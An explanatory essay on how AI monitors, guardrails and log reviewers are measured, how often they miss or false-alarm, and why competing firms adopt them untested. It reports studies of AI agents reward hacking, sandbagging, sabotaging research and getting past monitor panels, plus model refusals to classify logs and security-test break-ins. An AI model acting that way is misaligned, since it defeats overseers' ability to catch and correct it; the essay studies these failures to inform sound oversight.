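# How competition leads firms and regulators to accept AI oversight tools before their error rates are known

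## What oversight tools do and what their error rates mean

An oversight tool is software that watches a computer system, or the people who use it, and flags, blocks or reports whatever it classifies as bad. Antivirus programs and banks' fraud checks are examples. Newer tools watch AI systems, particularly AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, opening web pages and changing files. All of these tools miss some bad cases and raise alarms about some harmless ones. Testers can measure how often each mistake happens, but firms use these tools, and regulators accept them, before anyone has measured this. They do so partly because a firm that waits for the measurements may fall behind rivals that don't.

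### What the tools look like

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier and makes the decision instead. For each action that could do real damage, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, then allows or blocks the action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier. A blocked agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user.

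Other tools read the record afterwards. In four incidents that came to light in 2026, Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what its models had done, for similar cases. A first pass picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this pass flagged. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also turned to AI when it had to get through about 1,300 transcripts from agents involved in a hack, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

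The classifier in auto mode and the log reader are both monitors, meaning oversight tools that read an AI system's actions, outputs or written reasoning. The log reader runs after the action is over, so it cannot prevent it. OpenAI describes a monitor between these two, which follows a long session as it unfolds and can pause it. The user then reviews the session and may let the work continue.

A guardrail is a filter around an AI model. It checks what a user types to a chatbot before the model receives it, or the reply before the user does, and blocks what it classifies as unwanted. The classifiers against cyberattacks that Anthropic ships with its public models are an example. (The security tests that went wrong ran without them, as such tests usually do.)

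For comparison, a traditional malware detector checks each file on a computer against signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious code. A bank's software gives each card payment a fraud score, and the bank declines or queries payments that score too high. All of these tools sort cases into flagged and unflagged, so the same four numbers describe them.

### Four numbers and a threshold

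- Miss rate = bad cases the tool fails to flag ÷ all bad cases. The technical name is the false negative rate.
- False alarm rate = harmless cases the tool flags ÷ all harmless cases. The technical name is the false positive rate.
- Base rate = bad cases ÷ all cases.
- Precision = bad cases the tool flags ÷ all cases it flags.

The miss rate and the false alarm rate describe how the tool handles a given kind of case. The base rate describes the place where somebody uses it. Precision depends on both. If *m* is the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

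precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

To calculate any of these error rates, a tester needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test case, determined without using the tool.

Many tools compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. A threshold low enough to flag everything misses no bad cases but has a false alarm rate of 100%, while one high enough to flag nothing misses every bad case. The useful settings lie between these extremes, and the best one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

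Auto mode also accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, though in a slightly different way. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first stage, told to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions. Because it can cancel alarms but not add any, it can only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate. After both stages, the false alarm rate was 0.4% and the miss rate was 17%.

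### When bad cases are rare

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad (a base rate of 1 in 10,000), and its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
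| All actions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer will find about one bad action in every 112 alarms. At five minutes an alarm, it would take about 840 hours to find the 90 bad actions the tool flagged, and the ten it missed would remain undetected.

Lowering the miss rate barely improves precision. If the monitor caught all 100 bad actions, precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%, and the rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. The same monitor would be far more precise where bad actions are more common. If one action in ten were bad, it would catch 90,000 bad actions and raise 9,000 false alarms, for a precision of 91%.

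Stefan Axelsson described how the base-rate fallacy affects intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and a fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is ignoring how common an event is when estimating what an alarm means. Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

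Axelsson says the site's numbers were assumptions. Against the target based on them, several detectors in the published tests Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though the best came close. Axelsson also expected a security officer to learn quickly to ignore a detector whose alarms were usually false. There were no experiments on intrusion detection to confirm this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

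The article also uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. It defines the rate as the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, as above, but in places it uses "a 50% false alarm rate" to mean that half of the alarms are false. The monitor in the worked example has a false alarm rate of 1% in the first sense and 99% in the second, so anyone reading a seller's figure needs to know which sense the seller means.

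The base rate is even lower in reviews of agent logs. The four incidents at Anthropic consisted of seven runs, and Claude had 9.2 million transcripts to review. A reviewer with a false alarm rate of only 1 in 10,000 would have flagged about 920 harmless transcripts alongside those seven.

### What "98% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all cases, bad or harmless, that a tool classifies correctly. The monitor in the worked example is 99% accurate, although 99% of its alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the same actions, because it would be wrong only about the 100 bad ones.

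Testers often avoid that absurdity by making half of the test cases bad, but the resulting accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between missed bad cases and false alarms. Two sellers could both advertise 98% accuracy on such a set, even if one tool misses 4% of bad cases and never raises a false alarm, while the other misses nothing and flags 4% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 1 bad case in 10,000, every alarm from the first tool would be real, but only about one in 400 from the second would be.

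The test set matters as much as the mix. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, when tossing a coin would score about 50%. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, though Workado told customers it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's final order, in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them.

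### How much a test can show

Even a test on the right kind of case only estimates a tool's miss rate. If a tool misses 10 of 100 bad cases, its true miss rate may not be exactly 10%, because another 100 cases might have produced 7 misses, or 14. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated tests. Here the range is about 5% to 18%. With 100 misses in 1,000 cases, it would narrow to about 8% to 12%.

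A tool that catches every bad case in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent bad cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that misses 5% of bad cases will therefore catch all 50 in a 50-case test about 8% of the time. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact formula for drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The result is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, a tool with no misses in 50 bad cases could still have a miss rate of about 6%, and one with no misses in 300 could have a miss rate of 1%.

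The rule also applies to false alarms. Evidence that a tool meets Axelsson's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 harmless cases without a single alarm.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that the shortcut suits samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula is safer. Anthropic reported that its scan of 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because the exact formula still allows a miss rate of up to 53%. Even that limit is optimistic, since the formula assumes independent cases and all four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner.

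A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which test cases were sampled, so it does not widen when those cases differ from the ones the tool will meet in use. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors, run for the US military research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before. Testing on more of the familiar attacks would have narrowed the interval, but the estimated detection rate would still have been too high for new attacks.

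### Validation and premature acceptance

Validation means measuring a tool's error rates under the conditions of its use, well enough for the decision they inform. The same figures can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Anthropic calls auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step back for people who read every request carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once, whereas a false alarm from a fraud score can leave a customer without a working card.

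Premature acceptance means relying on a tool for a decision before anyone has validated it for that decision. This differs from relying on an imperfect tool. Users who know that a monitor misses about one dangerous action in six can add backups or human review where the stakes are high. They can't plan for the misses if, as far as they know, the rate could be 2% or 60%, even if it later turns out to be 2%.

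Knowledge of a tool's error rates falls into four states. In the worst, nobody has measured them, and people find gaps by accident. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, in July 2026, missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

Sometimes the seller has measured the error rates but does not disclose them. The buyer is then little better off than if nobody had measured them, except that the buyer can ask for them. Axelsson had a similar problem with the DARPA evaluation. Its organisers withheld the names of the systems they had tested, and US export restrictions prevented Axelsson from getting the data, so an outsider could not check the results or match them to a product.

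In other cases a figure exists but comes from the wrong test set, as the FTC alleged of Workado. Because the figure comes from a real test, people can easily assume that the tool's error rate is known.

The last state is knowing a tool's error rates in actual use. Anthropic came close to this for its own use of auto mode by measuring false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. A hospital whose agents run quite different commands has only a figure from someone else's test set until it measures the rates on its own agents' actions.

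A firm can learn a tool's false alarm rate within weeks of switching it on and still not know, years later, how often it misses harmful cases. False alarms are easy to notice because blocked customers complain and blocked programmers see their work stop. Until someone finds the damage or goes looking for misses, a miss looks the same as a harmless case that the tool correctly let through.

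## What has been measured about tools that watch AI systems

To count a monitor's misses, a tester needs bad cases already identified by other means. No public collection of realistic bad cases involving AI agents existed until late 2025. METR was by then using language models to check its own evaluations for cheating but couldn't tell how reliable those monitors were, so it put a collection together.

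### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed at least one behaviour METR was looking for. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless but expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of them, so it tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

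Most of the bad cases involve reward hacking or sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. When asked to make a training script run faster, one agent in MALT skipped the training and handed in the model it had started from. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. An AI model might do this to hide a dangerous skill from its evaluators.

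METR's staff found 103 reward hacks that nobody had prompted. They followed up suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", used some automated classification, and then read each candidate. They found no severe sandbagging this way, so they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had another model delete Claude's remarks about the instructions. This produced 1,505 runs, which include outright sabotage and selective refusals.

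Each monitor was a language model with a fairly basic prompt. It read a transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. METR also reports each monitor's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

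With only about 100 reward hacks, the 95% confidence interval around that 87% runs from roughly 79% to 92%. How METR found the hacks matters more than the sample size. A hack that left neither an odd score nor a telltale word was less likely to get into MALT, and a monitor might well miss the same hacks. While evaluating GPT-5, METR also used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors had missed. In another run, an agent slowed the clock that the scorer used to time its code. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, and its explanation was that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

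The 1,014 harmless transcripts are also too few to measure very low false alarm rates. By the rule of three, a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%. That rate would be excellent for METR's purposes, but in Anthropic's review of 9.2 million transcripts it would have meant about 27,600 false alarms.

The sandbagging figure is less trustworthy than the one for reward hacking because it comes from a model acting out sandbagging. METR says that these staged examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging could look just like a weaker model doing its best. Monitors also did worse on sandbagging when METR hid the agent's written reasoning from them, because some of the evidence appeared only there. METR advises against relying on this kind of monitoring to catch sandbagging.

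### A rerun with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures of about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

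OpenTools attributes the 98% catch rate on reward hacking to GPT-5, which was also the best monitor in METR's tests, where the top result was 87%. If that is right, newer models don't explain the improvement. A difference in the sample is one possible explanation, because METR published only 7,179 of its transcripts and withheld those on unpublished tasks. Whatever the cause, a monitor's catch rate can apparently change by about ten points when someone else repeats the test.

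Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A firm that switches its monitor to a newer model could run into the same refusals, which would not show up in a miss rate measured on the old model.

OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson estimated what would happen if such monitors read logs across a whole economy. Reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An estimate like this depends heavily on the base rate of bad cases, which can't be determined from MALT because METR looked for bad cases and staged most of them.

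Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% severe misrepresentation of success. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models ordinary instructions on 38 tasks and measured how often they cheated without being asked to. The rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrower programming tasks.

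The table applies METR's figures for reward hacking, 87% caught and 5% false alarms, to 10,000 runs at each of these base rates. It generously assumes the monitor would do equally well in every case.

| Base rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% (open-ended research tasks) | 2,654 | 348 | 88% |
| 2.9% (narrower programming tasks) | 252 | 486 | 34% |
| 2% (one behaviour in real coding sessions) | 174 | 490 | 26% |

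A reviewer of research agents could take most alarms seriously, but about three in four alarms from ordinary coding sessions would be false.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. They think the same monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, where individual mistakes matter less. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the need for validation. Because a monitor both misses bad runs and flags harmless ones, the share of runs it flags has to be corrected:

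true share = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

Here *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, as before. In the last row of the table, the monitor flags 664 of 10,000 runs, or 6.64%, and the correction recovers the true 2%. If the false alarm rate on this traffic is really 6% but the analyst still believes it is 5%, the monitor flags 7.62% of runs and the corrected estimate is 3.2%. An error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate therefore makes the behaviour look 60% more common than it is. Comparing two models, or two months, is safer, provided the monitor's error rates are the same for both.

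### Honest failures, new tricks and research sabotage

MALT's harmless transcripts make it an easier test than it may appear, because METR mainly asked monitors to separate bad behaviour from entirely benign runs. But agents can also fail without cheating, and one that makes mistakes and then marks the job complete can end up with a score well above its real progress, just as a cheating agent does.

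*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested how well a monitor can tell cheating from honest failure. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to match orders with delivery records in a simulation where it could inflate its own score. A program replayed every episode to establish what had happened, so the ground truth didn't depend on anybody's reading of the transcript. The main comparison had 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as monitor, caught 9 of the 14 attempts and flagged one of the honest failures. With so few attempts, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 84%.

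Llama 3.1 8B also served as a monitor, and its results depended almost entirely on the prompt. With one prompt, it caught 4 of the 14 cheats and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 cheats but also flagged 20 honest failures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a larger benchmark, found the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of the monitors it covered. Rewording a prompt may therefore do little more than change how readily a monitor flags behavior, and a seller can make this look like progress by reporting only the error rate that improved.

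Kezendirane also tried an exploit that no prompt mentioned. Gemini flagged none of the 25 cases. It usually described the agent's actions accurately but didn't count them as manipulation. The small monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that never took place. Training on more examples may not solve this. When *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a small model on 153,581 samples, the model improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to what it had seen. For known tricks, a language model may be unnecessary, since a check with two fixed rules caught all 14 of Kezendirane's cheats, with one false alarm.

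The best figures of autumn 2026 come from Huang and colleagues. In a second experiment, they allowed agents to cheat and collected 505 confirmed reward hacks. A panel of three language models, which saw only the submitted code and the reported score, missed 33 of them (6.5%) and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. However, a panel of language models with access to more evidence had also decided which hacks were confirmed. Any hack that fooled both panels was left out of the count, so the true miss rate could be higher. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid calling their labels ground truth.

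Their third experiment tests more directly how long such a figure holds. They told agents to get past the panel and gave them up to five attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 20% of model-task pairings when the agent learned only that the panel had rejected its work, and in 41% when it also received the panel's reasons and a record of its earlier attempts. These percentages count pairings, not single hacks, so they can't be compared directly with the 6.5%. Still, a miss rate measured on one attempt clearly understates how often an agent that can keep trying will get through.

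Sabotaged research is even harder to detect. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. The expert stood in for a future AI model with the same aim. Twenty-five auditors, who had AI assistance and could rerun code, spent up to 90 minutes on each record and rated the likelihood of sabotage.

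The human auditors' ratings had an AUROC of 0.59, which is not significantly better than guessing. At one threshold they flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones, while a lower threshold raised these figures to 82% and 73%. They fully identified what the saboteur had done in only 17% of opportunities. Claude Fable 5.1, working without human help, had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified the sabotage in 32% of opportunities. It is probably better than the human auditors at identifying sabotage, though with so few experiments the difference could be chance. The human and AI audits together failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 acts of sabotage.

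Half of the audited records were meant to be sabotaged, and the auditors knew it. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were, about 1.6% of the records flagged by the human auditors would be true cases. One person who already knew the honest results produced all the sabotage, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other saboteurs. But the study shows why it is hard to validate a monitor by having people check its work. The labels in MALT rest on human review. In this study, human reviewers could barely tell sabotaged records from honest ones, and the researchers had ground truth only because the saboteur told them what to look for.

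### What laboratories report about their own monitors

In these experiments, researchers tested monitors they had set up for the purpose. AI companies also run their own monitors on the agents their employees use. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that these monitors are now the main form of oversight for such agents. The companies publish much less than researchers do about how often their monitors fail.

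In March 2026 OpenAI said that the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, along with further cases. OpenAI also said that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The incidents that employees notice are likely to be the conspicuous ones, so a monitor could catch all of them and still miss most of the incidents that nobody noticed.

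A possible defence is that an agent would have to plan before evading a monitor, and that current models tend to plan in writing, which the monitor can read. This may be a good reason to expect few successful evasions for now, but it isn't a measurement, and it would stop applying if models began to plan without writing the plan down.

By October the system had grown, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, form the lowest layer. Above them are a language model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to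 defeat it, and audits current traffic.

Traffic audits come closest of these methods to filling the gap that OpenAI admitted in March. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only problems that somebody has already found or thought of. An audit can find other misses if it includes a random sample of sessions that the monitor did not flag. If bad sessions are rare, that sample has to be very large, and the reviewer has to be better than the monitor at spotting them.

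A miss rate also covers only the sessions that the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only 80% of bad sessions and misses 10% of those lets 28% of all bad sessions through. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators, working inside the companies, to test whether monitors cover every internal use as well as whether they detect an agent that goes rogue. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week outside test found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July.

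The companies also use monitors to measure how well their models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use as one of the main ways of doing this. A fall in the number of flags would then look like better behaviour, but it could also mean that the monitor had begun to miss more. Telling these apart requires knowing the monitor's miss rate on the newest model.

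Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on monitoring its models' use inside the company, with evaluations of the monitors that read logs afterwards. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Monitoring is one part of that argument, and much of the rest concerns what the models are able and inclined to do.

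METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

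Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, the episode is awkward for outsiders, because the people who saw more of the evidence were less impressed.

A newer kind of monitor relies on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team builds such tools, and in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that they form the basis of monitors already running in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor with a high or unknown miss rate can still be worth running as an extra check, as long as nobody removes another safeguard because of it.

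Evaluators also depend on AI tools, sometimes because they have little choice. When METR investigated the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had to review the agents' transcripts and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, according to Hall and Thompson. In its August 2026 report, METR said it had delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents" and might not have caught all their errors. It noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and said it had no protection against deliberately deceptive AI analysts.

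Because METR was candid, readers can discount its findings, but they can't tell by how much. Nobody had a labelled sample of those transcripts from which to calculate a miss rate, and making one would have taken time the investigators needed for the investigation. Anthropic faced similar pressure in its first search for break-ins, which overlooked the fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

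### Guardrails and their sellers

Companies that sell guardrails are more forthcoming with numbers, advertising detection rates of 95% to 99%. A guardrail that catches 95% of attacks misses five times as many as one that catches 99%. Detection rates also don't account for false alarms. If a chatbot handles a million harmless messages a day, each percentage point in the false alarm rate means 10,000 of them are blocked daily.

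Independent tests have produced lower figures. Richard Young's November 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models from developers including Meta, Google and IBM on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on newly written ones. One of IBM's models was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

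A likely explanation is that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts or similar ones, so their scores partly reflect memorization. Young's results give buyers good reason to ask where the prompts behind a figure of 98% came from, and whether the product's developers could have seen them. The results don't refute any particular seller's claims, because the guardrails in the study were models that anyone can download, and a commercial product might do better.

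Some public rankings don't solve this problem because they are run by a seller whose own product comes first. The seller may have chosen the prompts, decided which ones count as attacks and set the thresholds, and it could consult the test while improving its product. The ranking may still be accurate, but a buyer can't count it as independent support for the seller's other claims.

### Which error rates are known

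The tools in the worst position are those whose errors nobody has measured at all. They include METR's AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation. In March 2026 they also included OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, at least for misses on real traffic. OpenAI has since described tests that could measure those misses, but a test on past incidents would not be enough on its own.

Outsiders lack some of the evidence that Anthropic has about its monitoring of internal use. Anthropic has evaluated its monitors, and METR saw examples that the public did not. A guardrail seller that quotes a detection rate without a false alarm rate may have measured false alarms without publishing the result, or may never have measured them, and a buyer has to ask to find out which.

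Most of the published numbers belong in the third state once someone applies them to a different job. A guardrail's score on well-known prompts is a poor predictor of how it will handle new attacks. The results from MALT and from the experiments of autumn 2026 are sound for what they tested, but nearly all of them concern agents doing software or research tasks.

METR's own use of monitors to find reward hacking comes closest to the fourth state, in which error rates are known in actual use. MALT's transcripts come from the same collections of tasks that METR uses in its evaluations, people checked the labels, and METR chose the false alarm rate based on how many alarms its staff could review. But the test leaves out the hacks that METR never found, and the agents in MALT date from 2025 or earlier. METR would have to label new transcripts to know whether the 87% figure still holds for the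 models it evaluates now.

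## Why a competing firm adopts a tool without waiting for tests

Validating an oversight tool takes time. Competitive adoption pressure is the loss a firm expects if it waits for validation and its rivals don't. A simple game shows how this pressure can lead two firms to an outcome they both dislike.

### Two firms and an untested tool

Two firms compete in a market worth 100. Each wants to sell an AI agent that works unattended, and neither can do so without an oversight tool. A tool is on sale, but nobody has validated it. Each firm can adopt it and launch now, or wait for the tests. If both launch at the same time, whether early or late, they split the market evenly. If only one launches early, it gets 70 and the other gets 30.

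Each firm that uses the untested tool causes an expected harm of 30. The firm bears 10 of this itself, for example in refunds and lost goodwill, and other people bear 20. A firm that waits causes no harm. These are one firm's payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Firm waits | 50 | 30 |

Each firm is better off by 10 if it adopts, whatever its rival does, so both adopt. Each ends up with 40, but would have had 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders do worse than the firms, because they bear 20 of the harm from each tool, or 40 in all. Counting everyone, the market is worth 40, instead of the 100 it would have been worth if both firms had waited.

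Waiting becomes the better choice if firms bear more of the harm. Suppose the firm bears an amount *h*. If its rival waits, the firm gets 70 − *h* by adopting and 50 by waiting. If its rival adopts, it gets 50 − *h* by adopting and 30 by waiting. Waiting is better in both cases once *h* exceeds 20, so a firm that bore 25 of the 30 in harm would wait even if its rival had already launched.

The threshold is 20 because a firm gains 20 of the market by moving first, or loses 20 by moving second. A smaller head start, like more liability, gives a firm more reason to wait. If an early launch won only 55 of the market instead of 70, a firm that bore 10 of the harm would wait.

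A firm has to guess *h* because nobody knows how often the tool fails. If *h* is 25 and the firm believes it is 10, it will adopt the tool against its own interest. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn that AI companies may make a similar mistake, investing too little in reducing risks because they are overconfident about their systems.

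Among other simplifications, the game has only one round. If the same firms face the choice with every new tool, each can threaten to stop waiting for tests once the other has adopted a tool without them. A firm that adopts early then gains 10 once but loses 10 in every later round. It does better to wait if each round's profit counts for more than half as much as the previous round's. But the threat works only if each firm can tell whether the other waited.

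Real firms also have options between adopting and waiting, such as launching with the tool while keeping human reviewers, or letting the agent do only low-stakes work. A firm whose agents already run without checks may reduce harm by adding an untested monitor, so waiting isn't always harmless. The game's numbers are also invented, so it shows that competition can lead firms to accept a tool too early, but not how often this happens.

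### Why sellers have little reason to test

The dilemma would disappear if sellers tested their tools before offering them, because a firm could then adopt a validated tool at once. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) helps explain why sellers might not do this. It analyzes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, with used cars as the main example.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to the owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. At a price of 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market too. The average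 quality falls to about 0.38, which is worth 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the cars for sale are worth less to a buyer, on average, than the price, so nobody trades.

Guardrail buyers have a similar problem judging quality when every seller advertises a detection rate between 95% and 99%. A seller that spends a year halving its miss rate can't charge more for the improvement if customers can't see it. Akerlof points out that in such markets the return on good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers, by raising its average quality, rather than to the seller who paid for it.

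Akerlof's model doesn't fit perfectly, because it predicts a shrinking market and guardrail start-ups are attracting a lot of money. One possible reason is that sellers don't know the quality either. A guardrail company may have no idea how often its product will miss attacks on a particular customer's chatbot. Akerlof also shows that when buyers and sellers have the same information, trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality, so shared ignorance can keep a market going. It also gives sellers a reason not to run an honest test, since they might get a result they would rather hide.

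Most buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and colleagues distinguish search goods such as clothes, which people can inspect before they buy, from experience goods such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality can stay hidden even after use. For example, if a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. Because the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, he has a lasting temptation to sell more than the car needs, and competition between garages doesn't remove it.

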